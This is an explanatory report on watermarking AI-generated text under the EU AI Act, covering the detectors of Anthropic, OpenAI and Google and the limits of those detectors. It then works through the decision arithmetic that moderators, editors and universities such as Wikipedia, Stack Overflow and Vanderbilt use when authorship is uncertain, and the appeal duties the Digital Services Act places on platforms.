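A study for the European Commission (2026), dated May, assessed text-marking methods against five criteria from Article 50. Three of them bear on public access:

- Accessibility is how easily people can check for the mark and interpret the result correctly.
- Interoperability is whether one detection system could work for every provider and technology.
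- Reliability covers how consistently a method marks different kinds of text, and how hard the mark is to learn and forge.

The forgery results show that the first two can conflict with the third. Article 50 requires interoperability only as far as it is technically feasible, so a company can argue that it has to keep its key secret to prevent forgery. The split-key experiments weaken that argument as a reason not to offer a yes-or-no service, but support it as a reason not to publish a key.

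California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) gives less help with text. According to the think tank CEPA, it requires large providers to offer detection tools and to put information about origin in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. The state passed the act in September 2024, to take effect in January 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that new AI transparency rules took effect in California in August 2026, the same week as in Europe. A Californian who receives a suspicious picture should therefore have an official tool to try.

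### Who can test Claude's text

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026. Before the company described the method, United Nations University inferred a green-list scheme from published research and said this was speculation. Anthropic then explained that it uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that changes only the source of randomness the model uses to choose among likely words. The company has disclosed the method but kept the key secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends.

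The watermark applies worldwide because, Anthropic says, it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. By early December it covered all current Claude models and several older ones. Text from some of these older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer has changed the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the detector as a private preview. The eligible organisations are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access, and anyone can already use its free tool to read the signed metadata on image files.

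Individual writers are not on the list, so a university could test a student's essay for Claude's watermark, but the accused student would have to ask an eligible organisation to repeat the test. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, observes more generally that only the provider can run its own test and nobody can independently confirm the result. Even an eligible organisation has to trust Anthropic's answer, unless it tests the detector on texts of known origin. A public yes-or-no service would at least let both sides of a dispute submit the same text.

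A positive result for the mark means Claude was probably involved at some point, but Anthropic says the test cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. Somebody may also have changed the text after Claude produced it. As with any watermark, a negative result does not show that a person wrote the text. Factual passages and computer code, in particular, carry less of the mark.

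The day before Anthropic published this explanation, Stan (2026) objected in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the watermark would flag text Claude had only proofread, which the AI Act exempts. Anthropic answers that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses, and a few corrections may not leave a detectable mark.

The arithmetic of a green-list watermark supports Anthropic on light corrections, although Claude's method differs in detail. This example assumes a 1,000-word text in which half the words would be green by chance, and that 65% of the words Claude chooses are green. If Claude changes 30 words, it adds about 4.5 green words to the expected 500. The standard deviation is about 16, so the test statistic rises by only 0.3, far short of the usual threshold of 4. If Claude replaces 500 words, it adds 75 green words and the statistic reaches 4.7. The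 detector then flags the text just as it would if Claude had written everything, even though a person wrote half of it. Stan's worry is therefore justified for "proofreading" that amounts to a rewrite.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI treats text differently from other media. In May 2026 it opened a web page where anyone can check whether an image came from its tools, and in July it added support for audio files and automated access, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The checker looks for signed metadata and for Google's SynthID watermark, which OpenAI adds to its images. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive. According to OpenAI's help page, the tool is not designed to detect content from other companies' models.

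OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU over the following weeks. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that developers anywhere can also turn the watermark on for some models. OpenAI limits the detector to researchers and expert organisations, which it approves case by case. It calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

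OpenAI says it keeps the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The split-key experiments concern removal and forgery, so they do not address this risk. At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has fewer words to choose from. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

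These figures justify some caution. If the public submitted a million unmarked texts, the detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. A positive result on a 200-token passage would multiply by 80 the odds that OpenAI's model was involved, but a positive result on a text with a quarter of its words changed would multiply them by only 17. A negative result on an edited text like this would hardly change the odds, but many users would still read it as proof of human authorship.

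OpenAI could reduce the false positives by raising the threshold. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve, lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would cut the detection rate on 200-token passages from 80% to roughly 53%. The public detector would then miss a lot of AI text, but its positive results would be more trustworthy than those of the version OpenAI described. The company could also refuse short passages, as Turnitin does. The errors therefore seem to be more a reason to design a public detector carefully than to have none.

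Google has released more of its method. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google uses SynthID in Gemini and has published the code for its text watermark, which other developers can add to their own models. Nobody can test Gemini's text with the code alone, because the test also needs Google's key. People can ask Gemini to check pictures for SynthID, but those checks have also produced mistakes. OpenAI plans to publish the code for its text watermark too, but testing OpenAI's text will likewise require the company's key.

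Aaronson, who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, told EUobserver in December that he was "gratified" to see the EU law pass but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

### One text and a hundred keys

Even if every company opened its detector, readers would have too many to try. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open model, each with its own key. Someone who found a suspicious post would have to query a hundred systems, because nothing in the text shows which company to ask.

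False positives would also add up. If each of the hundred detectors wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, a human-written text has a 63% chance of at least one flag. At 0.1% each, the chance is still almost 10%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, every detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. By the same bell-curve estimate as before, a watermark like OpenAI's would then be detectable in only about 29% of 200-token passages.

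Publishing half-keys would solve the practical part of this problem, since one program could run all hundred tests at once. But the program would need the same strict thresholds and would have only half of each watermark's signal. Every participating company would also be giving forgers word-level scores.

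## What moderators can fairly do when authorship is uncertain

Most moderators cannot see how their detector works, and few can test a text for a watermark. They still have to decide whether to act on a suspicious post. Magazine editors and teachers face the same problem with submissions and essays.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A moderator can wrongly act against somebody who followed the rules, or wrongly pass a text that broke them. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) quotes the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, on the harm each mistake can do in publishing. An author who is wrongly flagged can lose a contract and their reputation. If a reputable publisher unknowingly publishes AI-written work, readers may stop trusting authors and the industry.

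Write p for the probability that a text broke the rule, A for the harm of a wrong action and P for the harm of a wrong pass. The expected harm of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the expected harm of doing nothing is p × P. Acting does less harm when

p > A / (A + P)

If wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it up, removal is justified only when the probability that the post is AI-written is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

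The relevant probability is that a post broke the site's rules. It depends on how common such violations are as well as on the detector, and it is often lower than the probability that the writer used any AI, because many sites allow some AI help.

Each possible step requires its own level of certainty that a post broke the rule, because steps differ in how much they hurt an honest author and how much harm they prevent. In these invented figures, leaving up a post that broke the rule does 1 unit of harm.

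| Step | Harm to an honest author | Harm prevented if the post broke the rule | Bar | Best step when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the author and leave the post up | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 20–80% |
| Delay the post until the author answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 80–94% |
| Remove the post | 9 | 1 | 90% | 94–99% |
| Ban the author | 98 | 2 | 98% | above 99% |

Moderators need little evidence to ask an author about a post, because answering takes an honest author only a few minutes and a delayed post can be released as soon as the author answers. A ban needs stronger evidence because it can cut people off from their readers or their work, and lifting it later doesn't restore what they lost in the meantime.

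The last column takes into account that moderators can choose between steps. Removal is better than doing nothing at any probability above 90%, but delaying the post is better than removing it until the probability reaches about 94%. Asking or delaying may also produce new evidence, an advantage the table doesn't include.

A small step can become a burden if the same person faces it repeatedly. Someone whose natural style triggers the detector will get the question after every post, and may leave.

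### Volume, reading time and deterrence

Neil Clarke edits *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 the number had doubled, and he temporarily closed the submission portal, NPR reports. If a first look at a story takes five minutes, an extra 1,100 stories add 92 hours of work a month. Clarke estimates that his own workload has grown by only about 30%, perhaps because an editor can reject a bad story after a page.

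Wikipedia's reviewers are volunteers. Its essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone who spends a minute generating an article that takes an hour to check breaks that contract, even if most of the article is accurate. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* says Wikipedia needs to be able to delete bogus content as fast as people can generate it.

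These burdens are part of the harm of a wrong pass, so they lower the bar for acting. If reviewing time raises that harm from 1 to 2 in the example, the bar for removal falls from 90% to 82%, which is still well above the bar for asking a question.

Moderators also want to discourage the next person. A penalty deters somebody when

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

A small chance of being caught may deter a student who could lose a degree, but it won't deter a spammer with a thousand throwaway accounts, who loses almost nothing when one is banned. Limiting how many posts a new account can make each day would probably do more against spam, and moderators wouldn't have to judge who wrote what. Severe penalties can also deter honest people, who may stop contributing if they fear a false accusation.

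### Four policies

A moderator can judge the content and ignore who wrote it. Detector errors then don't matter, and an honest author isn't penalized for a sound text. Wiki Education took roughly this view in early 2025, when its staff began finding more AI text in articles. They did not consider AI use a problem in itself if the content was accurate, since other editors could fix the style. The main objection is the time it takes, because checking facts is the slowest way to review a text. The policy also makes no sense where the author's own ability is being judged, as in an exam or a short-story prize.

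A site can instead require writers to disclose their use of AI. Readers can then decide how much it matters to them, and people with a good reason to use AI, such as writing in a second language, can do so openly. But the rule depends on honesty, and the people a site most wants to stop have the least reason to disclose. Promises not to use AI have a poor record, as the survey of ICML reviewers showed. Disclosure also has to be safe, because writers will soon stop disclosing if moderators remove every text that carries a disclosure.

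Under a third policy, moderators use flags only to select texts for a person to review. Suppose a magazine gets 2,200 stories a month, half of them written by AI, and its detector catches 90% of the AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The detector flags 990 AI stories and 11 human ones. The editors can read the other 1,199 first and the flagged ones later, so the 11 honest authors wait longer, but their stories still get read. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors himself, but he thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors this way if the editors check the results.

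The review can become a formality, because an editor who has just seen "98% AI" will probably read the story looking for confirmation. It helps if the editor reads each story before seeing its score, and if the review pile includes some randomly chosen stories that the detector cleared. Those stories also let the magazine estimate how much AI writing the detector misses, which in this example is 110 stories a month.

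The fourth policy is to remove a text on a flag alone. This is easiest to justify on a site with a huge volume of posts, a detector with a very low false-positive rate on that kind of text, and authors who lose little when a post disappears. Wrongly removing an anonymous product review may do no more harm than wrongly passing one, and the bar is then only 50%. In the magazine example, 99% of the flags are correct, but the magazine would still reject about 130 honest stories a year without reading them, and their authors would have no way to show the mistake. The policy also penalizes writers for permitted editing, which current detectors often flag.

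The third policy seems the best of the four for most sites that publish other people's work, with accuracy as the main test once a person opens the text. It takes much less reading time than the first policy, and a wrong flag does far less damage than under the fourth.

### Evidence besides a detector's score

Karr and colleagues argue that a university should treat a detector's flag as weak evidence and weigh it alongside drafts, revision history, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. They would sanction a student only when human judgement supports the conclusion that the student did not put in appropriate effort. Honest authors have to do something to provide each of these other kinds of evidence, and any of them can be unreliable.

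Drafts and revision history show how a text developed, which no detector can. They are easy to provide for someone whose software saves every version, but a person who writes by hand, or writes quickly and deletes old files, may have none. Sharing a full history can also expose private notes. A missing history is therefore weak evidence of AI use. A complete history is better evidence of human work, but it is not conclusive because it records when words appeared in a file, not who thought of them.

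A conversation about the work lets an author explain choices that a detector cannot measure. It works best soon after the writing, while the author still remembers the details. It is stressful, and it disadvantages people who are anxious or speaking a second language. It can also wrongly clear someone who has studied an AI-written essay carefully enough to explain it well. A conversation mainly tests whether people understand the text, which may matter more to a teacher than who wrote it.

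Phrases that a chatbot addressed to its user are much stronger evidence. The Decoder's *Here’s how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* lists "as an AI language model" and "turn0search0", a placeholder code that ChatGPT has left behind since February 2025 when trying to add a link. Checking for these doesn't burden honest authors, and hardly anybody types them by accident, although an article about chatbots may quote them. These checks catch only careless users, and they don't show how much of a text AI wrote, because someone who asked a chatbot to correct one paragraph could paste in the same phrase.

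Moderators can check for invented references, which are a fault no matter who wrote the text. The Decoder mentions book numbers that fail their built-in arithmetic check and broken links that no web archive has stored. Honest authors also mistype numbers and cite pages that later disappear, so moderators should ask the author before treating one bad reference as proof.

Citation problems in AI text have become harder to spot. Ellia Lebleu, who co-founded Wikipedia's AI clean-up project, said in an October 2026 interview that AI text often cites a real source but misdescribes it (林, 2026, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*). In an article about a beetle species, an AI-written passage cited German and French publications that were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. A volunteer has built an AI tool to find such mismatches, but Lebleu says it also makes mistakes, so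 a person still has to read the sources, which for the beetle article means reading German and French.

Experienced readers can recognise AI text well. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* cites a 2025 preprint in which expert readers recognised 90% of AI texts and mistook 3.3% of human texts for AI. When such a reader calls a text AI-written, the odds that it is are multiplied by about 27. But in the same preprint, people who seldom used language models did only slightly better than chance. In a study of German theses, readers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, so their judgment that a text was AI-written multiplied the odds by only 1.6.

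A moderator's confidence about who wrote a text is weak evidence unless somebody has tested that moderator's judgment on texts of known origin. An honest author may also find a moderator's hunch harder to answer than a detector's score, since the moderator may be unable to explain it. If the moderator has already seen the score, or reacts to the same features of style as the detector, the hunch and the score don't count as separate evidence.

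### Wikipedia's rules since 2025

In August 2025 Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule, known as G15, that lets an administrator delete an AI-generated article without the usual week-long discussion. The rule originally had two grounds for deletion, according to Slashdot's summary of 404 Media's report. One was text that a chatbot had plainly addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other was fabricated citations, meaning papers that don't exist or sources unrelated to the subject.

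Wikipedia's rule on LLM-generated pages first covered pages that only a language model could plausibly have written and that no person seemed to have properly reviewed, according to the Wikipedia page *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. Its title was then "LLM-generated pages without human review". By October 2026 the title had become "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages", which suggests that the test had changed from whether anybody had checked the page to whether AI had clearly produced it. That change would fit the general ban on AI-written articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that editors accepted the ban on 20 March 2026, after reports about language models had overwhelmed them for months.

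A high detector score is not a valid ground for speedy deletion under Wikipedia's criterion G15. Editors may use detectors to find suspicious text, but deletion under G15 requires signs that anyone can check. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models also warns that some editors naturally write like a language model, and it says that sanctions need evidence beyond writing style.

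For less obvious cases, according to 林, the clean-up guide suggests that volunteers start with odd phrasing or formatting, check whether the citations support the text, and then look at the article's first version and the same editor's other recent additions. Volunteers should talk to the editor first, and ask about AI use if they aren't sure. They can take cases they cannot resolve to a public noticeboard.

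This careful approach is slow when one person has added AI text to hundreds of articles. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, in its June 2026 version, therefore lets volunteers remove a whole series of one editor's additions without reviewing each of them. Three conditions apply:

1. The editor is blocked for AI use, is inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to a clean-up. Otherwise, volunteers must first reach a consensus at a noticeboard.
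2. If there is a block, the editor has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal is under way.
3. The additions match, in timing and pattern, other edits that volunteers have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

If the editor wrote nearly all of an article, a volunteer can propose it for deletion. Anyone who reviews the article and fixes it where necessary can remove the notice within five days. Otherwise, an uninvolved administrator checks the conditions and deletes the article.

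Presumptive removal deletes some sound text. It is easier to justify on Wikipedia than on most sites because it can be reversed. Any editor can restore the text, or ask for the return of a deleted article, by taking responsibility for it and checking every source. This reduces the harm of a wrong removal but leaves the checking to whoever defends the text. The condition on inactive editors is the weakest, because an editor who has made five or fewer article edits in 30 days counts as inactive and may not notice the removal. Volunteers must still link to a discussion that justifies the removal.

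Wikipedia is stricter about AI text in discussions. Editors may strike out or collapse comments that a language model obviously wrote. According to an explanatory essay, which is not a formal rule, administrators are likely to reject block appeals without further consideration if they look AI-written. This is understandable, because an appeal should show what the blocked editor has understood. But a wrongly blocked editor who uses AI to write clearer English could lose the appeal for the same reason they were blocked.

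### Stack Overflow and Vanderbilt

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022. The answers looked plausible, were often wrong and took almost no effort to produce. Volunteer moderators enforced the ban until late May 2023, when the company that owns the site told them to stop suspending people because of detector results or judgements about style. The company believed moderators were suspending too many people who had written their own posts.

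The moderators replied that they weighed several kinds of evidence and that the company had not shown them the data behind its claim. They also said the new standard of proof would leave nearly all AI answers in place. Many of them went on strike on 5 June. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on new guidance about acceptable evidence.

Part of this dispute was about which mistake is worse. The company feared losing contributors, while the moderators feared that programmers would rely on wrong answers for years. With different values for A and P, both sides could apply the decision rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions. They also disagreed about how often the moderators were wrong, a factual question that is hard to answer. Running a detector on answers from before ChatGPT measures the detector's errors, but not those of a moderator who also notices that somebody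 has suddenly begun posting ten long answers an hour.

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, a few months after Turnitin launched it. Vanderbilt had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them at Turnitin's stated false-positive rate of 1%. The university also objected that Turnitin did not explain in detail how the detector classified text.

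Those 750 flags need not all lead to accusations if teachers use each one only as a reason to look further. But teachers would have to investigate all of them, and some would probably treat the score as proof. Newer detectors could reduce the number of false flags. At the rates that Isley and colleagues measured for GPTZero's confident verdicts on admissions essays, 75,000 papers would produce between 75 and 225. Universities can also limit a detector's role, as Australian Catholic University did when it dismissed cases that had no other evidence.

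### The editors and writers in NPR's report

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, hoping to develop a book proposal. The client replied that several detectors had flagged the sample. McGraw said she had written it all herself, but the job was minor and she did not press the matter. The client hired somebody else.

The flags may not be why McGraw didn't get the job. The client told NPR that she chose the other writer for experience and fit, and she paid McGraw for the samples. McGraw believes the flags did matter. Because of them, she now avoids certain words and em dashes, and leaves out some commas in the hope that the inconsistency will look human.

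The client had results from more than one detector, but such results can differ sharply. NPR describes a June 2026 study that ran four detectors on 160 academic papers, with 40 each of human texts, AI texts, mixtures, and AI texts that a person had rewritten. Pangram was the most consistent, identifying AI use in 37 of the 40 mixtures and 37 of the 40 rewritten texts. A client who tries several detectors needs to know which results to give more weight.

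Publication can also make human writing more likely to be flagged. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector rated one of them machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model, which can mislead detectors that measure predictability. McGraw's sample was unpublished, so this could not explain why it was flagged.

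Clarke advises editors that "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". A magazine can reject a story for any reason, and a plain rejection does much less harm than a public charge of cheating. But the author never learns that a detector flagged the story, and so cannot correct a mistaken flag. If many editors use the same detector, a writer whose work it tends to misclassify could be rejected for years without knowing why.

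### What the EU requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires online services to tell users when they reject a post, rather than doing so silently. It applies to services that store and publish what users post, including those based outside the EU that have users there. A magazine choosing stories or a university marking essays falls outside these rules.

Article 17 requires a hosting service to give an affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, for breaking the law or the service's terms. The statement must include:

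- what the service has done, and for how long if the measure is temporary
- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated means to find the post or make the decision
- the law or term it applied, and why the post breaches it
- how the user can challenge the decision

There is an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, so a platform does not have to write to every spammer.

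Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain through a free internal system. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be fully automated. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to court or to a certified dispute-settlement body, whose decisions are not binding. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from Article 20 but not from Article 17.

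Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform whose terms ban AI-generated posts can let a detector make the first decision to remove a post, if it discloses this and provides a proper appeal. However, Article 14 requires the platform to enforce its terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, and a score of "98% AI" with no explanation gives the author little to answer. Article 15 also requires all but small platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These duties fall on the company that provides the service, so it is less clear how far they cover decisions by volunteers, such as Wikipedia's editors.

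### From a flagged post to an appeal

In this example, which uses invented figures, a home-repair forum employs 200 people and has users across the EU. Its terms ban AI-composed answers but let writers use AI to correct their language. A detector flags a 400-word answer that explains how to replace a washing-machine seal and cites three service manuals.

The moderators have investigated 100 earlier flags. In 70 cases AI had composed the answer, in 20 it had only corrected the language, and in 10 the author had not used it. The probability of a breach is therefore about 70%. Under the table of steps, the moderator should ask a question and leave the post up. The moderator finds no leftover chatbot phrases and asks the author, without accusing them, how they wrote the answer and whether they have a draft.

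The author hasn't replied after a week. The moderator doesn't count this against them, since people travel and miss messages. However, the moderator can't find one of the three manuals the post cites. On this forum, 30% of answers that break the rule cite a source that doesn't seem to exist, compared with 2% of other flagged answers. The missing manual multiplies the odds of a breach by 15, from 70:30 to 35:1, which raises the probability from 70% to 97%. That is enough to remove the post but not to ban the author.

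The forum sends a statement of reasons, in which it discloses that a detector selected the post and a person then decided to remove it. It also names the manual the moderator could not find, quotes the rule, and explains how to complain.

Two months later the author, who had been away, complains. They had used AI to correct the English in an answer they had drafted on their phone. They attach the draft and a photograph of the manual, whose number they had mistyped. A staff member who did not make the first decision handles the complaint.

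The manual exists, so it no longer counts against the author, and the odds of a breach return to 70:30. On this forum, 60% of people who followed the rule can produce a convincing draft when asked, compared with 10% of those who broke it. Because the author produced one, the odds fall by a factor of six, and the probability of a breach drops to 28%. The second moderator restores the post with the correct manual number and tells the author why. The forum also adds the case to its record of permitted AI use, which slightly lowers its estimate of how often flagged posts break the rule.
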